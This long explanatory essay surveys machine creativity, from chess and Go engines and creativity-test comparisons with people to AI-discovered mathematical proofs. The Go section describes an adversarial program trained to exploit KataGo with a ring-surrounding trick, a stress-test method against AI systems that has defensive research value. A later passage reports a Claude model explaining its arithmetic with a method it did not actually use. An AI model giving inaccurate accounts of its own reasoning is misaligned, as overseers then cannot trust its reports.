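Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested AlphaZero on 53 puzzles that included this position and others like it. Their version, trained relatively quickly, solved fewer than 4% of them, even with a million simulated lines of play for each position. In the original Penrose position, its network predicted a win for White, and its search then predicted a loss.

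The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its practice games from these positions, without showing it the solutions. It solved 96% of them, and all of them after the researchers changed how the practice games counted moves towards the 50-move limit. It therefore succeeded without the new kind of physics that Penrose's theory would suggest it needed. However, when it practised on one Penrose position and then faced another, its success rate was only about 12%, whereas a person who understood why the first position was a draw would probably recognise the second.

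Engines can differ from one another as much as they differ from people. In Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous endgame problem from the 1970s, White wins through a long series of unlikely moves. The former world champion Mikhail Tal reportedly solved it while walking in a park. *Chess AI* (2021) compared Stockfish with Leela on this puzzle, and Stockfish did better. Both engines were much stronger than Tal in ordinary games. Leela relies more than Stockfish on its network to choose which lines to search, so it may barely search a winning move that looks bad.

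### A team of AlphaZeros

People of equal strength often have different styles, and one may see what another misses. Zahavy and colleagues tried to reproduce this advantage by training ten AlphaZero players that shared a network. One player tried only to win. The others also received a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from the most similar player in the team. The size of the bonus depended on

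1 − (d / t)³

Here d is the difference between the two players' habits, and t is the researchers' target for that difference. When d is half of t, this factor is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, so the player gains by becoming more unusual. The factor is zero at the target and negative beyond it, which discourages play that is different but bad.

The players came to prefer different openings and pawn structures. To choose a move, the program let every player search and followed the one whose search looked most promising. The team was 50 Elo points stronger than a single AlphaZero that had played the same total number of training games, enough to score about 57% against it. The team also solved more of the difficult puzzles. This supports the idea that variety helps solve unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show that the variety has to come from a brain.

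### Simple plans that beat superhuman Go programs

The most striking failures were in Go, where no professional can expect to beat the program KataGo in a normal game. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it was not a good Go player in general. It usually let KataGo's stones form a ring around some of its own stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this strategy and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

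A rating can't reflect this, because ratings are calculated as if someone who beats a very strong player is probably even stronger. The result also shows that a program can play better than any person without understanding, as an ordinary club player does, that a surrounded group with no way to survive will be captured.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the attacking program could practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo for millions of games, and nobody can do that to a human champion. People may have weaknesses that only such an opponent would find. But a champion who lost to the same trick twice would look out for it in the third game, whereas KataGo did not learn between games.

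Programmers have only partly closed this gap. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including extra training on such positions. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat all three.

### Machine-composed puzzles

Composing a chess puzzle is closer to open-ended invention than playing a game, because there is no opponent to beat and a good puzzle has to interest people. In 2025, Xidong Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on existing puzzles, then rewarded them for producing new positions with a single winning move that was hard to see. They measured this difficulty using statistics from chess engines' searches. The proportion of counter-intuitive puzzles rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in a large collection of puzzles from human games.

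Human experts rated a selection of the machine's puzzles as more creative and enjoyable than puzzles from a book, and nearly as good as classic compositions. Three well-known experts also praised a booklet of the machine's puzzles. The puzzles were new, and the experts found them surprising and valuable, so the best of them count as inventions. However, people designed the rewards and chose the puzzles for the booklet.

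Machines can also partly predict human taste. University of Toronto's *U of T Engineering researchers use chess AI to understand human creativity* describes a network that predicted with 79% accuracy whether players would label a move brilliant, using the lines of play that engines explored after the move. A program like this could help select puzzles, but it would learn what people already admire, and an original puzzle might change their taste.

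### How far chess resembles other invention

Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher, argued after Deep Blue's victory that chess is a poor test of the mind. In *Chess is Too Easy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), he pointed out that a mindless program could in principle play perfectly by following every line to the end. He proposed a harder test, in which a person and a machine each write a short story from the same opening sentence. Bringsjord thought machines would never match the best human authors, because good writers imagine what it is like to be their characters, which requires consciousness.

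A mindless program could also print every possible 500-word story, but it would have no rule for picking out the great ones. The chess program could identify the winning lines because the rules define checkmate. Bringsjord's argument is therefore more convincing as a point about evaluation than about consciousness.

Many inventors, like the story program, lack a quick, definite measure of success. A pump may be cheap but hard to repair, and people may disagree about whether price or ease of repair matters more. It may take decades to learn whether a new theory has merit. In chess, every finished game has a definite result, so a program can learn from it without anyone's opinion.

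The rules of chess are also fixed. In Boden's terms, a player can explore what the rules allow but cannot change them. When Kramnik wanted to make chess more interesting, he proposed new rules and used AlphaZero to see how games would play out under them. AlphaZero could explore each version, but Kramnik had decided that the game needed changing.

Finally, computers can play practice games very quickly. A laboratory that ran one experiment a day would need about 120,000 years to match AlphaZero's 44 million games. Success at chess is therefore the best guide to fields where a computer can test ideas quickly and reliably. That describes much of mathematics far better than it describes medicine, although even in mathematics a computer can't tell whether a theorem was worth proving.

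## Whether people and language models reach ideas in the same way

Language models can take the same creativity tests as people, with the same instructions, so psychologists can compare their answers directly. It is much harder to compare how people and models arrive at those answers, but researchers have begun to try by comparing activity inside models with brain scans.

### Scores on creativity tests

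In the Alternate Uses Test, using a brick as a paperweight counts as more original than using it to build a wall. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave the test to 256 people and three chatbots. The chatbots did better on average, partly because some human answers were poor, but the best human ideas were at least as good as the chatbots'. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, compared GPT-4 with 151 people on this test and two others, and GPT-4 was more original on all three.

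These scores seem to contradict the claim that algorithms cannot find new uses for things, but the models' training data may have included some of those uses. The tests are older than the models, and many sample answers are online. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review, therefore treats GPT-4's lead in Hubert and colleagues' study as an upper estimate. GPT-4 also produced a long list of answers, which the researchers cut to the length of each person's list. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* (Carolus, Koch and Feng, 2025) found that people compare better with AI when they have more time and clear instructions.

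Another common test, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. A program works out how similar the words in each pair are, based on how people use them in a large collection of text. The score is

100 × (1 − average similarity)

For example, three words with pairwise similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have an average similarity of 0.2 and a score of 80. Ten words make 45 pairs.

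Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4 beat the average person, and Google's Gemini Pro roughly equalled them. In a wider comparison that included models released up to June 2025, several beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people. GPT-4's score rose when the researchers increased its *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. At the highest temperature they tried, its average was 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

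Shen and Uzzi (2026) used the same task in *Human versus Machine Creativity*. They compared 9,198 people with 215,542 model responses and found people slightly ahead on average, according to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of Shen and Uzzi's paper, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, reports that people were also ahead among the highest scores. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models with up to 2.4 trillion parameters in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* and found that each increase in size helped less than the last, so larger models may not close the gap.

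Scores on this task are weak evidence of inventive ability. As *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out, the task mainly measures novelty, and a list of ten unrelated words is not useful. A program that could look up the similarities between words could produce an excellent list without having any good ideas. People who score high tend to have other creative abilities too, but the same may not be true of machines.

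Studies of more practical ideas have produced conflicting results. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), raters gave people's ideas for new products an average novelty of 40.6%, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4's. But in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), raters found every model, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, more original than people. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) suggests that such contradictions come from differences in how researchers run the tests.

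Language models seem to be about as good as an average person at suggesting original ideas, or better, but the best people have usually done better than the models. However, most comparisons with the best people used models that are now well over a year old. An average person is also a low standard for invention, since most people never invent anything important.

### Equal originality, less variety

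Language models tend to resemble one another more than people do in their answers to creativity tests. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared 102 people with seven models from different companies. On the Alternate Uses Test, the average originality score was 0.711 for the models and 0.696 for the people. The study also measured how much answers differed in meaning, with 0 indicating the same meaning. The average difference was 0.738 between people and 0.459 between models.

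Two groups can be equally original even when one is much more varied, because originality here depends on how far each idea is from the object, while variety depends on how far the ideas are from one another. Imagine a map with the brick at the centre and every idea 5 kilometres away from it. People's ideas are scattered around the circle, so two of them may be 10 kilometres apart, while the models' ideas are all in the same village.

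The word lists that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues collected show the same pattern. More than 90% of the lists from one version of GPT-4 included the word "ocean", while the most common word in the human lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%. Instructions make the models' answers differ a little more. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score, the average difference between models rose to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

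Different companies' models seem to be giving increasingly similar answers. Patel and colleagues gave the Alternate Uses Test to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average difference between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. One likely reason, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), is that companies train their models on much of the same web text, using similar methods.

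The extra variety in people's answers includes some good ideas that the models miss. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how far each human answer was from a set of answers by GPT-5-mini. One task asked for unusual uses for a brick, such as breaking it down to make dye or playing "extreme Jenga" with it. The human ideas furthest from the model's were no less original than the others. When the researchers compared people with 66 models instead, raters judged the human ideas furthest from the models' to be slightly more original. In another task, people suggested ways to solve a problem between people, and the solutions furthest from the model's were more original and about equally good.

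Variety is useful to inventors because most ideas fail. Suppose that each new idea has a 1% chance of working. If 100 people each have a different idea, and the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If 100 models all have the same idea, the chance is still 1%. Engineers can ask a model for many ideas and tell it not to repeat itself, so the disadvantage is probably smaller in practice.

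The lack of variety in models' answers does not show that models reach ideas differently from people. People have had different lives, while the models have read much of the same text. A hundred people who had read only the same books might also give similar answers.

Differences in which tasks people and models do best are better evidence of how each reaches ideas. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), people produced valid analogies more often than valid factual associations (32.9% against 22.1%). Models did better than people at both, but did better at associations than analogies (59.0% against 53.4%). Models tended to name people and places and connect them through facts such as who wrote what, while people more often chose everyday objects and feelings. This suggests that people and models search for connections differently, although the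 results may only reflect differences in what each has learned.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Listing uses for a brick is very different from making a scientific discovery, so some researchers have tested models on research ideas instead. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a study in which Chenglei Si and colleagues compared proposals from experts and a language model, all about ways of prompting language models. Expert reviewers who did not know the source of each proposal rated the model's as more novel. However, the model had generated many ideas to choose from, while each person contributed only one.

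The team then tested whether the ideas worked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea from an expert or from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the main method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores out of 10:

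| | Human ideas before | AI ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. This shows that the reviewers had overrated the AI ideas when they could read only the proposals, which is a reason to distrust any comparison that relies on ratings of untested ideas, including most of those above. The study does not show that people had better ideas. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, the difference could easily be due to chance. The study used a model from 2024, and a newer one might do much better.

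Models also seem more likely than people to produce research ideas that connect separate lines of work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, identified a few earlier studies that each of 11,683 published papers had built on, then gave summaries of those studies to nine models and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the ideas in the human papers. People more often did other things, such as explaining a puzzling result or measuring something new. Combining ideas now seems to be the most common kind of creativity in machines, although Margaret Boden once thought it was the hardest kind for them.

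The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The models saw only four to eight summaries and were instructed to look for gaps across those papers, which is close to asking them to connect the papers. The human authors had read far more and could also learn from their own failed experiments.

### Comparing language models with brain scans

Similar answers can come from different processes, so some researchers have looked inside the models. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used existing functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 170 people taking the Alternate Uses Test. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to brain activity. People saw the name of an object and tried to think of the most original use for it. In a control task, they thought of its most prominent physical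 property. For a kite, one person suggested "a paper to write on" in the first task and "rectangular" in the second.

The researchers gave the same instructions to 24 language models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and recorded the models' activations. They compared these activations with brain activity using *representational similarity analysis*, a method that compares which objects each system represents as similar. A direct comparison isn't possible because no part of a model corresponds to a particular spot in the brain.

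For example, suppose there are only three objects. The researchers measure how different a brain's activity patterns are for each pair of objects, and do the same for a model:

| Pair of objects | Difference in the brain | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Brick and bucket | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Brick and kite | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Bucket and kite | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two systems give different numbers but rank the pairs in the same order, with the brick and the bucket most similar and the bucket and the kite least similar. The alignment is therefore 1, the highest possible. If the model's order were exactly the reverse, the alignment would be −1.

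Brain scans are noisy, so even two people's scans match only partly. The researchers therefore divided each score by how well that person's scans matched the average of the others. A score of 0.05 would become 0.5 if the match between people were 0.10. They did this for every layer of a model and kept the best result, which makes the final scores somewhat too high.

The researchers focused on the default mode network, which earlier experiments had linked to creativity. Before the models began to answer, alignment with this network was closer in larger models (r = 0.55) and in models whose answers another language model judged more original (r = 0.52). Both relationships weakened after the models had answered. This might mean that models and brains start out similarly and then diverge, or comparing different families of models may have hidden the pattern. Within Google's Gemma family, both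 relationships remained very strong, although the family included only five models.

Neither relationship appeared when the task was about the objects' physical properties, or when the researchers looked at a brain network involved in movement. This is the best evidence that the relationships have something to do with creative thinking. However, in most settings, the models' overall alignment with the default mode network was about as high in the control task as in the creative one. Much of the alignment may therefore reflect general knowledge of the objects, which any system that can identify bricks and buckets would have.

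Training also seemed to affect how closely a model matched brain activity. The researchers divided people's answers into more and less creative ones and compared the brain activity behind each group with variants of Meta's Llama model. A variant trained to be creative aligned with the activity behind the more creative answers but not reliably with the activity behind the others. A variant trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning aligned negatively with the activity behind the more creative answers, meaning that objects with similar representations in the model tended to have different ones in the brain.

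This could mean that training a model to reason makes it less like a creative person, but a similar reasoning version of another model, Qwen, did not show the negative alignment. The models were also small and differed in more than one respect, so the reasoning may not have been the cause.

The relationship with originality is also weak. Without the smallest model, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.40. When the researchers compared only the models' rankings, it was 0.26, which could easily be due to chance. The relationship with size held up better in these checks.

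Alignment compares how a model and a brain arrange the objects, not the steps that lead to an idea, so even a perfect alignment would not show that they use the same method. Two librarians might put the same books on the same shelves even if one read every book and the other copied the subject codes from a catalogue. An fMRI scan also blurs together several seconds of brain activity, during which a person may consider and reject more than one use.

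### Whether hard problems lead to similar solutions

Engineers did not design language models to resemble brains, but the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have proposed a general principle that could explain any resemblance. Their *contravariance principle* holds that the harder a task is, the fewer possible solutions it has. Two systems that both manage a hard task are therefore more likely to have found similar solutions.

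Suppose a system has a million possible designs and each new requirement rules out 90% of those that remain. After one requirement, 100,000 designs are left, so two engineers working separately would probably choose different ones. After five requirements, only ten are left. If invention is very demanding, brains and machines that are good at it may have to work in similar ways.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as neural networks improve, their representations become more alike because they are all learning about the same world. A network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text should both come to represent dogs as more like wolves than teapots. Huh and colleagues found that the representations of better language models matched those of image models more closely. The name refers to Plato's idea that people see only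 shadows of a deeper reality.

Chess offers some support for this theory, because AlphaZero developed representations of many human chess concepts without studying human games. But chess also shows the theory's limits, since Stockfish and Leela both play far better than any person even though Stockfish searches many more positions than Leela. Even when a problem has few solutions, they may not resemble one another, so the last ten designs in the example might be ten completely different machines.

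Some of the apparent convergence may also result from how researchers measure it. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued that common measures of similarity tend to rise as networks get larger, even without a real resemblance. After they corrected for this, much of the overall convergence disappeared, although different networks still tended to place the same items near each other. A similar problem might affect the relationship between model size and brain alignment, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same models showed almost no such relationship in the control task (r = 0.09).

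The theory also does not explain why language models give such similar answers to the Alternate Uses Test. A brick, for example, has many good uses, so the task does not force models to choose the same ones. Shared training data is a more likely reason. Convergence is more plausible for problems with few good solutions, such as designing a wing, where physics rules out most shapes.

If the theory is right, a machine might have to work somewhat like a brain to match human invention, but engineers would not have to copy a brain to build it. They could train the machine on hard enough problems and let the resemblance develop.

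### Whether language models borrow human thinking

A simpler reason why language models might resemble people is that they learn from what people have written. Chutaux (2026), in *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, argues that training data shapes what a model can "represent, recombine, and invent". A critic could go further and say that when a language model has a good idea, it is using borrowed human thinking. Its success would then not be evidence that a method unlike the brain's can work.

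A model can borrow an answer or a way of thinking. If it suggests a use for a brick that it read about on a website, the idea belongs to whoever wrote the website, just as the puns of Ned Block's conversation machine belonged to its programmers. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking new questions and checking whether anyone has published the answers. If a model produces a proof that nobody had found, it cannot have copied the whole proof.

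A language model that produces a new proof might still have learned the way of thinking behind it from human writing. That writing includes textbooks, worked examples and arguments, so a model that learns to continue them may also learn how mathematicians approach a problem. But text usually leaves out most of what happens in the writer's brain, and a model can learn to produce the same words by a different process.

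A language model that learns from human writing does not always learn the human method. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One group of features inside the model estimated the size of the answer, while another determined that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method that children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned that explanation from text but used a different method to get the answer. This example does not show how models come up with inventions.

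Training can also take models beyond what people have written. Developers now give models problems whose answers a computer can check, let them try many approaches, and reinforce the ones that succeed, some of which may be new. But the models start with a great deal of human knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much of their success depends on it.

People borrow ideas too, as Turing pointed out, and an engineer who learned physics from textbooks can still invent a pump. But people as a group built up their knowledge without an earlier civilisation's writings to learn from, and no language model has done anything comparable.

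Researchers could test how much a model depends on thinking borrowed from people by removing every use of a method, such as proof by contradiction, from its training data and then giving it problems that people normally solve that way. If the model rediscovered the method or found another that worked, that would show it didn't need to have read about the method. If it failed even with much more computing power, the objection that models depend on borrowed thinking would be stronger.

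Because language models learn by imitating people, their inventions are weaker evidence that a method unlike the brain's can match human invention, though they are no less useful. AlphaZero and the program that designed NASA's antenna are clearer evidence because neither learned by imitating people, although both worked on much narrower problems.

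## What machines have invented, and how

By December 2026, machines had produced algorithms, proofs and designs for scientific instruments that no person had thought of. We can better judge how much of the inventing the machines did by asking what was new in each case, who chose the problem, how the machine produced and checked its candidate solutions, and whether people can follow the result. Most of the best cases come from mathematics, where Penrose thought programs would lack the necessary insight.

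### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves computer programs in much the same way that an earlier program improved NASA's antennas, but language models propose the changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A person explains the task, supplies a simple program to start from, and writes an *evaluator*, which is another program that scores any candidate.
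2. AlphaEvolve takes programs from its collection and asks language models to change them.
3. It runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. It adds only the highest-ranked correct programs to the collection, then returns to step 2.

The ranking also rewards some variety, so that the collection doesn't fill up with near-copies of one program.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices by the textbook method takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the textbook 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which may include the square root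 of −1.

Mathematicians already knew methods with as few as 46, but those rely on *a* × *b* being equal to *b* × *a*. This is true of numbers but not of matrices, so the methods fail when the entries are themselves blocks. AlphaEvolve's method still works on blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix. Splitting a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix into a 4 × 4 arrangement of blocks five times over gives

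49⁵ = 282,475,249 multiplications with Strassen's method

48⁵ = 254,803,968 with AlphaEvolve's

That is about 10% fewer, although the practical gain is smaller because computers also spend time on additions and on moving data.

AlphaEvolve's language models improved a program that searches for multiplication methods by starting with random numbers and adjusting them until the products come out right. The rewritten program, not the language models, then found the method with 48 multiplications through an ordinary numerical search. Anyone can check the method by multiplying out its formulas, but checking it doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough.

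People soon improved on it. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method with 48 multiplications that needs no complex numbers. Other researchers have built systems similar to AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### Points exactly one unit apart

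In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a unit square make four such pairs, while the four corners of two equilateral triangles that share a unit side make five.

With many points, a square grid is a good start. In a 10 × 10 grid with neighbours one unit apart, 180 pairs are at the right distance. Erdős noticed that shrinking the grid can increase this number. In the original grid, 288 pairs are a chess knight's move apart, a distance of √5. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 puts those pairs one unit apart.

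On larger grids, better choices of distance make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, for any fixed positive number δ, however small, the number of pairs should eventually stay below

n¹⁺ᵟ

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjectured limit on the number of pairs in an arrangement, by proving that arrangements exceeding it exist for infinitely many values of *n*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Erdős had posed the problem, but the disproof was new, and specialists could follow it.

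### The Jacobian counterexample

The next famous conjecture to be resolved concerned polynomial maps, which turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point. If the determinant is not zero at that point, neighbouring points end up in different places, but distant points may still end up together. Similarly, when someone winds thread around a reel, neighbouring bits lie at different points of the circumference, while bits exactly one turn apart lie at the same one.

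The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, holds that a polynomial map is reversible if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem.

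The map takes three numbers, x, y and z. With p = 1 + xy and q = 4 + 3xy as abbreviations, it returns

F₁ = p³z + y²pq

F₂ = y + 3xp²z + 3xy²q

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so according to the conjecture no two points should have the same result. The point (0, 0, −1/4) is easy to work out, because x and y are zero, and it gives (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take the point (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so p and q are both −1/2, and

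F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends the two points, and a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same result. It therefore cannot be reversed, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions and above. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. Within a day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the calculation with a proof-checking program (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

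The map was hard to find, though it is easy to check. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant of a map of this kind could contain terms of up to the 18th degree. All of them except the constant have to cancel, which gives about 1,300 equations. Each of the three formulas has at most 120 adjustable coefficients, or 360 in total. With far more equations than coefficients, a solution seems very improbable, and Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find one.

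Mathematicians then worked out a reason for most of the miracle. Consider the cubic polynomial

t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6 = (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

There are three ways to write (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) as a linear factor times a quadratic one, depending on which bracket stands alone. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, and the cubic alone doesn't show which pair it came from. But if the pair changes only slightly, the roots 1, 2 and 3 move only slightly, so it stays clear which root belongs to the linear factor. The operation is reversible near each of these pairs but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs.

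These polynomials have too many coefficients for a map from three numbers to three numbers. Tao describes how to add conditions that leave only three free numbers on each side. The right conditions give essentially Fable's map, but he had no fully satisfying geometric reason why they work.

This explanation came after the discovery, so it shows how someone could have found the map, not how Fable did. Still, within days, a machine's result that first looked like a miracle had become an idea other mathematicians could use. The two disproofs also count against Felin and Holweg's expectation that language models would side with the prevailing view.

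### The quasi-Riemann proof

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers, and mathematicians can predict quite accurately how many there are up to a given size. How far the true count can stray from the prediction depends on the Riemann zeta function, which extends the sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

to complex values of *s*. The function is zero at infinitely many places. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all of these zeros, apart from some that are well understood, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The weaker *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1.

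If that number is θ, the count of primes up to x differs from the prediction by at most about x to the power θ, ignoring smaller factors. For the roughly 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, the prediction could be wrong by about 10²¹ if θ = 7/8, but by only about 10¹² if θ = 1/2.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 377 results, including an internal model's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis with θ = 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker one.

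The main paper is 199 pages long, but its main idea is fairly simple. To rule out zeros, it is enough to show that the positive and negative terms in a certain long sum nearly cancel. Instead of estimating this sum in isolation, the model placed it in a large family of similar sums, many of them almost copies of it, and showed that the sums in the family are small on average. For example, if the squares of all the sums in a family add up to at most 10,000, and 100 of those sums are almost the same size as the original sum, then the square of the original is at most about 100, so the original is at most about 10.

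To control the average, the model used special functions connected with cubes. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the new techniques in OpenAI's release, found no earlier use of these functions for this purpose. But the functions were familiar. Alexander Dunn, whose work the proof relied on, told Quanta that it was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In Boden's terms, the model combined ideas instead of changing the rules. The combination was far from obvious, because number theorists had expected to need new concepts.

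Experts had worked through the argument within two weeks, and others soon built on it. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) uses the result to sharpen estimates in another part of number theory, and reports that two mathematicians extended the proof to a much larger class of functions with another AI system's help. By November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) had given a proof by a different route. Its author supplied the idea, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first version, and the author improved it. This proof excludes only zeros with real parts above 599/600, but is much shorter than the first proof.

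### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, writes that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Alpöge says that he proposed combining two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and that Claude then took the argument far beyond the mathematics he had mastered. The proof draws on much of the number theory of the last 50 years, which Claude had learned from human writing.

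Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of publishing a paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs in steps so small that a computer can check each one. Nobody has read all of it, and reading one line every second without stopping would take more than six months.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

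- **The statement.** Specialists had already written the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib and examined the wording carefully.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **The match.** Two comparison tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's version and not some easier statement that resembles it.
- **The steps.** Several independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Two of the checkers come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

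Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

Volunteers first tried to shorten the code by deleting everything the final theorem did not use, but this would have removed only about 8%, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Most of the code was needed because it built up theory that Mathlib lacked, and the final argument took up just 6.6% of the code. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic employees and Claude released a shorter, rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of checks.

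Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, but the November draft still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how well people had understood them, and put this one last. But mathematicians are keen to learn. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

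### Whether a proof has to give people understanding

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that results like this are not yet solutions. Their *After Math* (2026) is about a machine-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, but their argument applies equally to the Riemann hypothesis. They distinguish a *logical* proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere.

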